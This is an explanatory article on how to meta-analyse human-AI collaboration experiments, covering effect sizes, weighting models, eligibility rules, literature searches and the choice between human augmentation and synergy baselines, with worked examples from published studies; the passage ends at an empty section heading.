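# Meta-analysis of human-AI studies: how to combine results from different tasks, systems and measures

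## Human-AI experiments and how their results are pooled

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies of one question. In research on human-AI collaboration, the question is usually how well people perform a task when an AI system helps them. Researchers run experiments in which people classify photographs, diagnose patients or write texts, with and without the AI, and compare the scores. Hundreds of these experiments have appeared since 2020, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis treats each experiment as a primary study and averages the results of all those that meet a stated rule for inclusion.

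People outside the field also cite the averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on the changing role of human judgment, concludes from one of them that a human with AI generally outperforms the human alone. How well the average supports that conclusion depends on what the experiments measured and how the analysts combined their results.

### A typical experiment

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, used a design that is common in the field. Participants read hotel reviews and decided which were fake. In one condition they worked alone. In another they saw the AI's prediction for each review, sometimes with a note on how accurate the AI is for reviews of that kind, and then gave their own answer. The researchers knew which reviews were fake, so they could also score the AI's predictions without human input. Vaccaro,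 Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, report that accuracy was 55% for the humans alone, 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the humans with the AI.

Whether the human-AI team's 69% is a good result depends on the baseline, meaning the performance it is compared with. The team did 14 percentage points better than the humans alone, which researchers call human augmentation, but 4 points worse than the AI alone. Human-AI synergy requires the team to beat both, so this experiment showed augmentation without synergy.

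Cabrera and colleagues ran the same procedure on photographs of birds, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. Humans alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The team again showed augmentation, and this time also synergy, because it outscored both humans alone and the AI alone.

Most experiments with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) compare people with and without the AI but do not score the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. In the trial, 70 clinicians worked through up to six patient cases in an hour. For each case they wrote possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who did not know where an answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale, which took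 more work than scoring a label of fake or genuine. One group of 43 clinicians answered first with ordinary resources such as search engines, then consulted a customised version of GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, and revised their answers. The other 27 had the AI from the start.

The first answers of the 43 clinicians who consulted the AI second served as the human baseline. The researchers drew 30 of the model's initial responses, five per case, for the AI baseline. Clinicians alone scored 75%, those who consulted the AI second 82%, and those who used it first 85%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract, and its lead over the teams was small enough to be due to chance. The 75% and 82% come from the same clinicians before and after advice, while the 85% comes from different clinicians, so the design mixes within-person and between-person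 comparisons.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used the same cases and scoring scheme but had less encouraging results. Half of its 50 physicians had access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

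One trial found that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 7 to 10 points, and the other found a gain of 2 points, though the true gain may be zero. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the second trial's interval extends to 8 points and so allows a true gain of 7. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the customised system and its prescribed workflow may explain the rest. Two trials are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and analysts hope to resolve such disagreements by pooling many studies.

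### Pooling three studies

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) is a chapter in the handbook on systematic reviews that the health-research organisation Cochrane publishes. It describes meta-analysis as a two-stage process. Analysts first express every study's result in the same form, then take a weighted average.

Some studies measure accuracy and others measure minutes or essay grades, so analysts convert the results to effect sizes, which express differences on a scale that all the studies share. The usual choice here is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone spot 60% of fake reviews, people with an AI spot 68%, and the standard deviation in each group is 10 points. Then g is about 8/10, or 0.8. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024)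 explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that this scale is based on how much participants within a study differ from one another. In the 2024 synthesis, each participant's score is their average over all the cases they judged. A positive g means that the team did better than the baseline, and a negative g means it did worse. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

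Every effect size is an estimate from a limited number of people. Its standard error is how much the estimate would typically differ from the study's true effect if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. Two groups of 50 give a standard error of about 0.20, and two groups of 200 give about 0.10, so halving the error takes four times as many people. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

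Here are three invented studies of human augmentation, with the weight that each receives under two different models.

| Study | Participants | g | Standard error | Weight if all share one true effect | Weight if true effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, fake reviews | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25 (17%) | 5.6 (31%) |
| Doctors, X-rays | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 (67%) | 6.7 (38%) |
| Crowdworkers, news summaries | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25 (17%) | 5.6 (31%) |

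The plain average of the three effects is 0.50. This average gives the doctors' study the same weight as each of the others, although that study has four times as many participants. The standard method is to weight each study by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Each small study then has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, and the large one has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The weighted average is (25 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.60) / 150 = 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.46.

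That interval is valid only if all three studies estimate the same true effect and their results differ only by chance in who took part. This is hard to believe, because the first two results differ by 0.70, about three times the standard error of the difference between them. Differences between true effects, beyond sampling error, are called heterogeneity.

A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between studies and estimates the mean of those effects. Analysts estimate the variance of the true effects (tau-squared, here 0.14 by the simplest method), add it to each study's squared standard error, and weight each study by the inverse of the sum. The small studies now each get a weight of 1/(0.04 + 0.14) = 5.6 and the large one gets 1/(0.01 + 0.14) = 6.7. The weights are nearly equal because even a perfectly precise study would measure only its own true effect, not the mean.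 The average rises to 0.48 and its interval widens to between 0.01 and 0.94. This interval is probably still too narrow, since three studies are too few to show reliably how widely true effects vary.

The same data have now produced 0.50, 0.30 and 0.48. The 0.30 is an estimate of a single effect that all three studies are assumed to share, whereas the 0.48 is an estimate of the average of effects that differ. An effect of that average size may not occur in any actual group of people.

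To investigate why the doctors gained so little, analysts can test moderators, which are study features that may go with larger or smaller effects. They do this by comparing subgroups of studies or by meta-regression, a regression of effect sizes on study features. In the example, the doctors' study differs from the others in its participants, task and size all at once, so analysts cannot determine which of the three matters. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. Larger collections make it easier to separate the effects of different features, but the difficulty remains because nobody assigns tasks or participants to studies at random.

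A single experiment often yields several effect sizes. The trial by Everett and colleagues compares two ways of using the AI with one human baseline, so it yields two augmentation effects. These are correlated because both depend on the score of the same 43 clinicians, and treating them as two independent studies would overstate the evidence. Both syntheses described below use a model that nests effect sizes within experiments, which lets them include far more effect sizes than experiments.

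### Two syntheses and their averages

The most widely quoted averages come from the 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It covers 74 papers published from January 2020 to June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems they studied were not generative.

Two years later, the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their data release of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers. Each paper had to compare the human alone with the human-AI team, but a score for the AI alone was optional.

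| | 2024 synthesis | AutoAnalysis (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human augmentation: g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Evidence for augmentation | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes, 451 experiments |
| Human-AI synergy: g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Evidence for synergy | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments |

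An augmentation of 0.64 means that people with AI scored, on average across the experiments, 0.64 standard deviations above people without it. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 6.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of the people working alone. The 0.53 in AutoAnalysis corresponds to 5.3 points and about 70%.

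The synergy figures use a stricter baseline, which is the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was higher in each experiment. Teams in the 2024 synthesis fell short of this baseline by 0.23 standard deviations on average, or 2.3 points on the same imaginary test, and those in AutoAnalysis by 0.35, or 3.5 points. These negative averages mean that the better partner, working alone, would on average have scored higher than the team. That partner was the human for 121 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 synthesis, so a negative average does not mean that teams generally did worse than the AI.

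All four confidence intervals exclude zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the direction of any of these averages. But the intervals describe uncertainty about the average, and a single experiment's result can fall far outside them. The experiment with bird photographs, for example, showed clear synergy, although the average for the collection is negative.

Unlike the two averages in the 2024 synthesis, the 0.53 and −0.35 in AutoAnalysis do not describe the same set of experiments. Only 9% of the effect sizes in AutoAnalysis came with a score for the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments behind that 9% may differ systematically from the rest.

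The agreement between the two syntheses is more informative. Their primary studies hardly overlap and mostly involve different kinds of AI, but both syntheses found that teams did better than humans alone and worse than the better partner alone. This makes it less likely that the 2024 result was peculiar to older systems. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that teams have got worse, because the two intervals mostly overlap.

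### How the pooled experiments differ

In both syntheses, sampling error accounts for less than 10% of the variation among effect sizes. Deeks and colleagues answer the old complaint that such averages mix apples and oranges by saying that this is reasonable if the question is about fruit. By that reasoning, a pooled average suits a broad question such as whether AI helps people. It is less suited to a hospital that wants to know whether a particular system will help its radiologists, because the pooled experiments may resemble its situation very little.

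The most visible difference between the experiments is the task. Of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 synthesis, 336 come from decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number. Examples in *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press release for the synthesis, include classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases. The other 34 effect sizes come from creation tasks with open-ended answers, such as summarising social media posts or generating images.

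The AI's accuracy also varies, depending on the cases as well as the system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on 68.9% of 1,886 items, but on only 37.7% of those where its confidence was low. Selecting hard cases therefore lowers the AI's accuracy in an experiment. Some experiments have no working AI. In the 2024 synthesis, 65 effect sizes come from "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, in which researchers simulate the system and can set its accuracy. AutoAnalysis excludes these.

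Studies also differ in what participants see on the screen and in how the human and the AI divide the work. The AI explained its output in 142 of the 370 cases and showed its confidence in 101. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither gain was distinguishable from zero, but physicians with AI advice did better overall. The format of the advice also made a large difference.

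In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 synthesis, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A few experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. In one, the AI classified the images on which it estimated that its confidence would be higher than a person's, and passed the rest to a person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for humans alone and 75% for the AI alone.

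Participants also differ between studies. Some are doctors, others are students, and 164 of the 370 effect sizes come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Researchers pay participants by different rules and check their attention in different ways, which affects how hard they try.

Finally, the outcome may be accuracy, error, speed or the quality of a text, and a participant's accuracy may be calculated from 15 images in one experiment and 500 in another. Hedges' g puts all of these results on one scale. Gains of half a standard deviation in speed and in diagnostic accuracy therefore both enter the average as 0.5, although a hospital would probably not value them equally.

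## Mapping the studies and deciding which to include

Before analysts can average experiments this varied, they have to find them and decide which ones belong together. Some researchers do only the first step and publish a design-space survey, which catalogues the tasks, AI models, forms of assistance and outcome measures that experimenters have used, without pooling the results. Such a survey can include papers that a meta-analysis must leave out, such as those that report no standard deviations or test only whether participants understood the AI. It doesn't estimate how much AI helps, but it is a good guide to which questions have enough studies to pool and which have almost none.

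### What the catalogues contain

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, catalogued experiments on AI-assisted decisions. A later version appeared at the FAccT conference in 2023. They went through the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of seven conferences, mostly on human-computer interaction and language processing, and then followed citations in both directions. They included papers that evaluated something with human participants, involved a decision, and aimed to understand or improve people's performance or experience rather than the model. They kept more than 80 of over 130 candidates, although they give the number as more than 100 in the abstract. They excluded co-creation, so the survey does not cover writing or drawing with AI.

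Lai and colleagues sorted the tasks by field. The most common legal task, used in eight papers, is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In other fields, participants forecast sales, approved loans, classified leaves or chose medicines for imaginary aliens. Lai and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the availability of data. Researchers often study reoffending because there are well-known public datasets on it, and they rarely study hiring, despite public concern about AI there, because datasets are scarce.

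Two tasks from the same field may not be comparable. Medicine, for example, includes both diagnosing cancer and labelling clinical notes. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest describing tasks by their stakes, the expertise they need, how subjective they are, and where the correct answers come from. In some tasks, such as recognising a horse in a photograph, the correct answers are themselves human judgements, so AI can do little more than catch lapses of attention. In others, such as predicting reoffending, the answer depends on later events, and a model may find patterns that people miss. An analyst who pools both kinds of task averages over two different reasons why AI might help.

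The survey lists more papers with "shallow" models, such as logistic regression or decision trees (36), than with deep neural networks (about 20). In 11 papers, researchers simulated the AI. Some papers appear under more than one type. The assistance usually included a prediction, often with an explanation, but 16 papers showed participants no prediction. Seven papers had participants answer before they saw the AI's prediction, and only six gave outcome feedback, which let participants learn the correct answers as they went. For performance, 27 papers measured accuracy or error and 17 measured time.

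Lai and colleagues found that experts seldom took part in the experiments, even when the tasks called for expertise. Participants typically made a series of isolated decisions, so the experiments show little about training, workload or what happens after months of use.

Newer catalogues cover more studies but have some of the same gaps. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, 2025) reviewed 206 studies from 2018 to 2024 and identified 24 factors that influence how well people and AI perform together. Only nine of the studies involved large language models. *Taxonomy of Reliance on AI* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) focused on how people rely on AI advice and adopted the inclusion rules of Lai and colleagues almost word for word.

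The most detailed recent map is for healthcare. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work, with some studies in more than one group. Only 86 of the 140 compared people with and without the AI. Four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured what happened to patients.

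Strong and colleagues also report that 121 of the 140 studies had favourable results. They rightly warn against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness. A favourable result could be a more accurate diagnosis, a faster report or clinicians liking the software, and a tiny benefit counts as much as a large one.

### How eligibility rules change the answer

The 2024 synthesis required a score for the AI alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues could take both averages from the same experiments. The requirement also excluded tasks that one partner cannot do alone and much of the early research on generative AI.

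Vaccaro and colleagues dropped this requirement for AutoAnalysis. Keeping it would have excluded 397 of their 451 experiments. The synergy estimate still uses only the remaining 54. These may over-represent tasks with clear answers, because scoring the AI alone is easy with an answer key but expensive when experts have to grade essays.

Leaving out experiments that do not score the AI alone could change the estimate considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 classification experiments score the AI alone and find an average synergy of −0.5, while 40 writing experiments do not score it but have a true average synergy of 0.2. The published estimate would be −0.5, but the average over all 50 would be (10 × −0.5 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.06. No statistical model can recover the 40 missing results from the other 10.

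Restricting studies by date or type of AI can change the result just as much. The 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives separate averages for several subsets of its studies, and these approximate the results they would have reported under narrower inclusion rules.

| Studies kept | Effect sizes | Synergy: g (95% confidence interval) | Augmentation: g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
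| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.98) |
| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.74) |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.77) |
| Published in 2023, to June | 65 | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.81 (0.53 to 1.09) |
| Shallow models only | 107 | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) | 0.58 (0.42 to 0.75) |
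| Deep learning only | 198 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) |

A team that stopped its search at the end of 2021 would have reported a synergy of about −0.5, and a team that started in 2022 would have reported roughly zero. Augmentation hardly depends on the search dates. The later studies in AutoAnalysis average −0.35, which counts against reading the rows for the four years as progress. The mix of tasks and systems that researchers chose each year explains the differences between years at least as well.

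### Search terms, databases and preprints

Reviewers can only apply their rules to the papers their search finds. The six reviews discussed so far searched in quite different places.

| Review | Where the reviewers searched | Records | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Seven conferences, citations | over 130 | over 80 |
| Schaschek and colleagues | ACM Digital Library, AISeL, ScienceDirect, Web of Science | 5,721 | 53, before a citation search |
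| Göndöcs and colleagues | Web of Science, Scopus, ACM Digital Library, PubMed, AISeL, Google Scholar | 1,958 | 206 |
| Strong and colleagues | MEDLINE, Scopus, Web of Science, Cochrane Library, Google Scholar | 17,463 | 140 |
| 2024 synthesis | ACM Digital Library, AISeL, Web of Science, citations | 5,126 | 74 |
| AutoAnalysis | ACM Digital Library, Web of Science, twelve earlier reviews, citations | 15,495 | 420 |

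The ACM Digital Library covers computing, AISeL covers information systems, and PubMed and MEDLINE cover medicine. But search terms can matter more than the database. Göndöcs and colleagues searched PubMed for phrases such as "human-AI collaboration" and got 61 records. Medical researchers who test an AI on X-rays apparently seldom use such phrases.

The search for the 2024 synthesis could miss relevant studies in a similar way. It required each abstract to contain a word for people ("human", "expert" or "participant"), one for AI, one for collaboration and one for the method, such as "experiment" or "user study". The abstract of a randomised trial in which radiologists read scans with AI help might contain none of the listed words for people or method. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked the references and citations of every paper they included, which would catch some of these trials.

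AutoAnalysis depends much more on citations. Vaccaro and colleagues started with 1,759 records from the database search and the studies in twelve earlier reviews. Their AI agents then collected everything that the included papers cite and everything that cites them, and repeated this as new papers qualified. This method finds studies whatever words their abstracts use, but it favours the fields of the twelve reviews, which include education, programming and clinical medicine, and misses studies with no citation link to the rest. The agents could open ACM papers directly but had to look for free copies of the others, so a paper behind another publisher's paywall could be left out regardless of its quality.

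Both syntheses exclude preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. This rule screens out some careless work, but it also removes recent experiments, and perhaps disappointing ones if journals are slow to accept them. AutoAnalysis cites Ju and Aral's field experiments on teamwork with AI agents in its introduction, but the rule excludes them because they were still in a preprint. Göndöcs and colleagues, by contrast, accepted preprints to capture recent studies. In a field that moves this fast, an analyst could reasonably include preprints and report the average with and without them.

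Many papers do not report the standard deviations that analysts need to compute Hedges' g, and some have to be excluded for this reason. For the 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated missing standard deviations from confidence intervals or raw data where they could. They also wrote to researchers for missing figures and, if nobody answered, read values off published graphs. They excluded papers for which none of this worked. Leaving out the effect sizes they estimated changed the synergy average only from −0.23 to −0.21.

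### Broad and narrow questions

Even a complete search can return studies that should not be averaged together. Strong and colleagues argue that this is true of healthcare, where effectiveness means something different in each kind of work, and they recommend grouping the evidence by clinical task. Studies of documentation measure time saved and how well the software fits the working day, studies of diagnosis measure accuracy, and studies of triage measure how quickly urgent patients reach treatment. The clinician's role also differs between tasks, from checking a drafted note before signing it to weighing an AI's opinion on a scan.

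A useful test of whether two studies belong in the same average is to imagine that they disagree. Suppose a trial of note-taking software finds an effect of 0.8 and a trial of X-ray software finds −0.4. The average of 0.2 would not help a hospital decide whether to buy either product. If both results instead came from trials of similar X-ray software in similar hospitals, a third such hospital could not know which result it would get, so it would need both the average and the spread around it.

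A meta-analysis can address a question as narrow as whether AI helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. The software marks suspected polyps on the live video, and the doctor decides what to remove. Researchers can compare the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma with and without the software. If doctors find an adenoma in 40 of 100 patients without it and in 46 of 100 with it (invented figures), the effect is six more patients per hundred. Analysts can pool that difference across trials without converting it to standard deviations, and a hospital can weigh it against the cost of the software. Since the AI cannot perform the examination alone, human-AI synergy does not apply, and the eligibility rule of the 2024 synthesis would exclude every such trial.

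Narrow questions leave few studies to combine. Of the 88 diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues found, 67 compare people with and without AI, and 36 of those also report the AI alone. Dividing the 36 by type of scan, disease and the doctors' experience would leave only a few in each group, or none. A narrow answer also gives little guidance about new tasks. An analyst who narrows the question after seeing the results can unintentionally pick the subset with the most attractive average.

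A broad question lets analysts look for moderators, since they can only learn whether the type of task matters if they include more than one type. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2-part framework for matching patients to trials, describes a meta-analysis of intermediate breadth by Liu and colleagues, which included 52 studies from across healthcare. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off, a comparison that required studies of more than one way of working.

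But a broad collection can still include very little evidence on the reader's question. The 2024 synthesis includes only three experiments in which researchers divided the work between human and AI in advance. Their average synergy is 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a sizeable loss or a large gain. More searching will not help if nobody has run the experiments. This is one reason to run integrative experiments, which sample many combinations of conditions in one study.

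For most purposes, it makes sense for analysts to collect every study that bears on the general question, average results only within groups that make sense to a user, and then compare the groups. This works only if they define the groups before they know the results.

### What to write down before searching

Reviewers therefore register a plan before they start. They can still change the plan if they report the change. Strong and colleagues registered five research questions, merged them into three when they wrote the paper, and explained why. Missing eligibility criteria are harder for readers to deal with than reported changes. The 2024 synthesis covers only peer-reviewed work, but it mentions this in its limitations and not in its list of eligibility criteria. Someone who repeated the review using only that list would include preprints.

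For the colonoscopy question, a plan could settle the following points:

- The comparison is between examinations with and without software that marks polyps on live video, by doctors of similar experience.
- Only working software counts. Simulated systems do not, and neither does software that only classifies polyps the doctor has already found.
- The main outcome is the share of patients with at least one adenoma that a pathologist confirms. Examination time is secondary, and the analysts will not combine the two.
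- Trials must assign patients to the two conditions at random.
- The plan names the databases and gives the exact search terms for each, the languages, and the first and last dates with a reason for both.
- Preprints qualify, and the analysts will repeat the calculation without them.
- If a paper lacks a number they need, they will write to its authors, wait a stated number of weeks, and then either estimate the number by a stated method or exclude the trial.
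- They will pool trials of trainees and of experienced doctors separately, and will list the results without an average if a group has fewer trials than a minimum they set in advance.

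## Choosing what the human-AI team is compared with

Analysts also have to name a baseline in the plan for a synthesis, because one experiment can show a gain against one baseline and a loss against another. If they have scores for the human alone and the AI alone, they can compare the team with the human, the AI, the better of the two or the worse. In the supplement to their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues give an average for each comparison, all from the same 370 effect sizes. The table shows these averages beside the results, in percentage points, of Cabrera and colleagues' experiments on fake reviews and bird photographs.

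| Team compared with | Name | Fake reviews | Birds | Average g, 2024 synthesis (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human alone | Human augmentation | +14 | +9 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The AI alone | AI augmentation | −4 | +17 | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| The better of the two | Human-AI synergy | −4 | +9 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The worse of the two | Negative synergy | +14 | +17 | 1.14 (0.90 to 1.38) |

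These differences come from scores of 55% for the human, 73% for the AI and 69% for the team on reviews, and 81% for the human, 73% for the AI and 90% for the team on birds. "Negative synergy" means that a team does worse than both partners. The average of 1.14 is positive, so teams usually did much better than the weaker partner.

On average, teams beat humans by 0.64 and AI by 0.30, yet fall short of the better partner. This can happen because the better partner is the AI in some experiments and the human in others. If the team had scored 83% on the birds, its average over the two tasks would have been 8 points above the human's and 3 points above the AI's, but 1 point below the average for the better partner on each task.

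A meta-analyst also has to define the "team". Cabrera and colleagues recruited 25 people for each condition of each task and tested two kinds of help. Some participants saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw a note on 10 of the 30 items giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the 69% and 90% come from the participants who saw the notes. Those who saw only predictions did not score significantly higher than unaided participants in either task. On two similar species of woodpecker, this group did worse than people without AI because they trusted predictions that were right only one time in five.

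### Matching the baseline to the decision

A manager deciding whether to give staff an AI system needs the comparison with the human alone. If a travel website's moderators check reviews unaided, the 14-point gain is the relevant figure. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats outperforming the human alone as a minimum standard, since many studies met it by giving people an AI that was more accurate than they were. People can then improve just by accepting all of its advice. Participants who copied every AI prediction about the reviews would have scored 73%, more than the team's 69%.

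If the website already uses the AI to check reviews automatically, its manager may ask whether to add people. The relevant comparison is then with the AI alone, and here adding people would lower the score by 4 points and add the cost of their wages. The same comparison is misleading as evidence for giving people AI. In a third task, sorting satellite photographs, people alone scored about 90%, and neither kind of help made a significant difference. Comparing the team with the AI alone, which scored 73%, would show a large gain, although the people would have done about as well without the AI.

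A manager choosing between people alone, AI alone and a team should compare the team with the better of the other two. If the human is the better partner and outperforms the team, people should work without the AI. A synthesis that reports synergy should therefore also report which partner was better. Few decisions depend on the comparison with the worse partner, which is mainly useful for detecting teams that do worse than either partner alone.

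When law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues consider human augmentation a suitable measure. The AI's own score is still worth reporting, because it shows how much accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice.

### Rare and costly errors

All four comparisons usually rest on average performance, but institutions may keep people involved for other reasons. A referee of the 2024 synthesis raised this objection in the *Peer Review Information* file that Nature Human Behaviour published with the paper. The referee argued that algorithms can already beat people on average at tasks such as bail decisions and radiology, but that institutions still insist on human involvement because they worry about unusual cases. In software, the referee added, even an error rate of 0.1% can be crippling. The referee expected that teams would rarely beat the better partner as AI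 improved, but did not think this would end human-AI collaboration.

The authors agreed that the point was important. They added the comparison with the human alone and a recommendation that future studies use measures that account for the expected harm from different errors.

Only the second change answers the objection, because human augmentation also averages over all cases. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 errors, 5 of which are missed cancers, while a team reading the same scans makes 70 errors but misses only one cancer. The AI is more accurate, at 95% against 93%. But if a missed cancer is 500 times as harmful as any other error, the AI's errors add up to 45 + 5 × 500 = 2,545 units of harm and the team's to 69 + 500 = 569.

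Ordinary experiments are too small to show whether people catch the rare errors. Twenty-five participants who judge 30 items each make 750 judgements. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would have nearly an even chance of never coming up, and one or two instances would not show how often people catch it. To test the referee's argument, researchers would have to plant such errors, and then allow for participants meeting them more often than they would at work.

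The authors originally treated an improvement over the human alone as a kind of "weak synergy". They adopted the term "human augmentation" after another referee pointed out that the AI gains nothing from such an arrangement, and that Word and Photoshop improve human performance in the same sense.

### Why the better score tends to be too high

The better-of-two baseline is too high on average, which makes synergy look smaller than it is. Analysts choose whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and a lucky partner is more likely to score higher.

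When the human and the AI have the same true mean, the larger of their observed means overestimates it by about 0.56s on average, where s is the standard error of each observed mean. This assumes that the two errors are independent and normally distributed. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the observed means is unbiased, so the bias is half the expected distance. The difference between the observed means has a standard deviation of s√2, so the expected distance is s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π, and the bias is s/√π.

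If 25 people work alone and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their mean, s, is 2 points. If the AI's mean score has the same standard error, the baseline is too high by 1.1 points, which lowers g by about 0.11. With 100 people, the reduction is about 0.06.

The full bias applies only when the partners are equally good. If one partner's true mean is higher by s, the expected excess over that mean falls to 0.20s, and if it is higher by 2s, to 0.05s. In the review experiment, the human and the AI were 18 points apart, many times the standard error, so the bias was negligible. The formula also assumes that both scores are uncertain. Cabrera and colleagues used a simulated AI that made exactly 22 correct predictions out of 30 for every participant. With one score fixed like this, the bias for equally good partners is 0.40s. The bias also shrinks if the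 human and the AI judge the same cases and tend to get the same ones wrong, because chance then tends to move both scores in the same direction.

This bias is unlikely to explain the average synergy of −0.23. It could produce that figure on its own only if the partners were equally good in every experiment and each group had only about six people. But it could matter in small experiments with closely matched partners. Researchers can avoid it by using separate data, such as a pilot study, to decide which partner is the baseline. Testing several versions of the team and reporting only the best biases the result in the team's favour for the same reason.

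### Ratios and statistical combinations

*A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) keeps the usual baselines but proposes dividing the team's mean by the baseline's mean. This ratio is easy to understand and does not depend on how much participants differ from one another. Across 79 published results, the average ratio was about 1, which means no improvement, and the highest was 1.36.

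The supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, an earlier version of the 2024 synthesis, explains that a ratio requires a scale with a true zero. For example, 100 degrees Fahrenheit is not twice as hot as 50. Even with a true zero, the result depends on what researchers count. In the bird task, the team had 1.11 times as many correct answers as the human alone, which looks like a modest gain, but only 0.53 times as many errors. Vaccaro and colleagues replaced the ratio with Hedges' g during peer review.

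A human-AI team's accuracy can also be compared with the accuracy that a statistical model can reach by combining separate human and AI judgements. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Image-recognition models classified the same photographs, but the participants never saw the models' answers. A statistical model then combined the two sets of judgements, using estimates of each source's reliability from other photographs.

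On the most distorted photographs, the combination was right 74.8% of the time when it used both partners' confidence to settle disagreements and corrected for their typical mistakes, and 63.6% of the time when it did neither. Such a result can serve as a target for a real team. If people who see the AI's advice do worse than a formula that combines their independent answers with the AI's, the team is wasting information.

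Steyvers and colleagues also used an unusual baseline, comparing each human-AI pair with both a pair of humans and a pair of AI models. They counted the human-AI pair as complementary only if it beat both. This test is stricter than beating one human and one AI, and it suits a hospital that already has two doctors read every scan and is deciding whether an AI should replace one of them. Human-AI pairs had an advantage because a human's judgements were less correlated with an AI's (about 0.4) than with another human's (about 0.7). Even a model that was less accurate than a person could be a better partner than a second person, but only if the human and the model were fairly close in accuracy.

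Other work on statistical combination uses different baselines. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compares the combination with a single human, and studies the effect of being uncertain about quantities that Steyvers and colleagues' theory treats as known. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* requires the team to beat each partner alone. An analyst who records whether a paper found "complementarity" has to check which baseline it used.

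### How much the team could have gained

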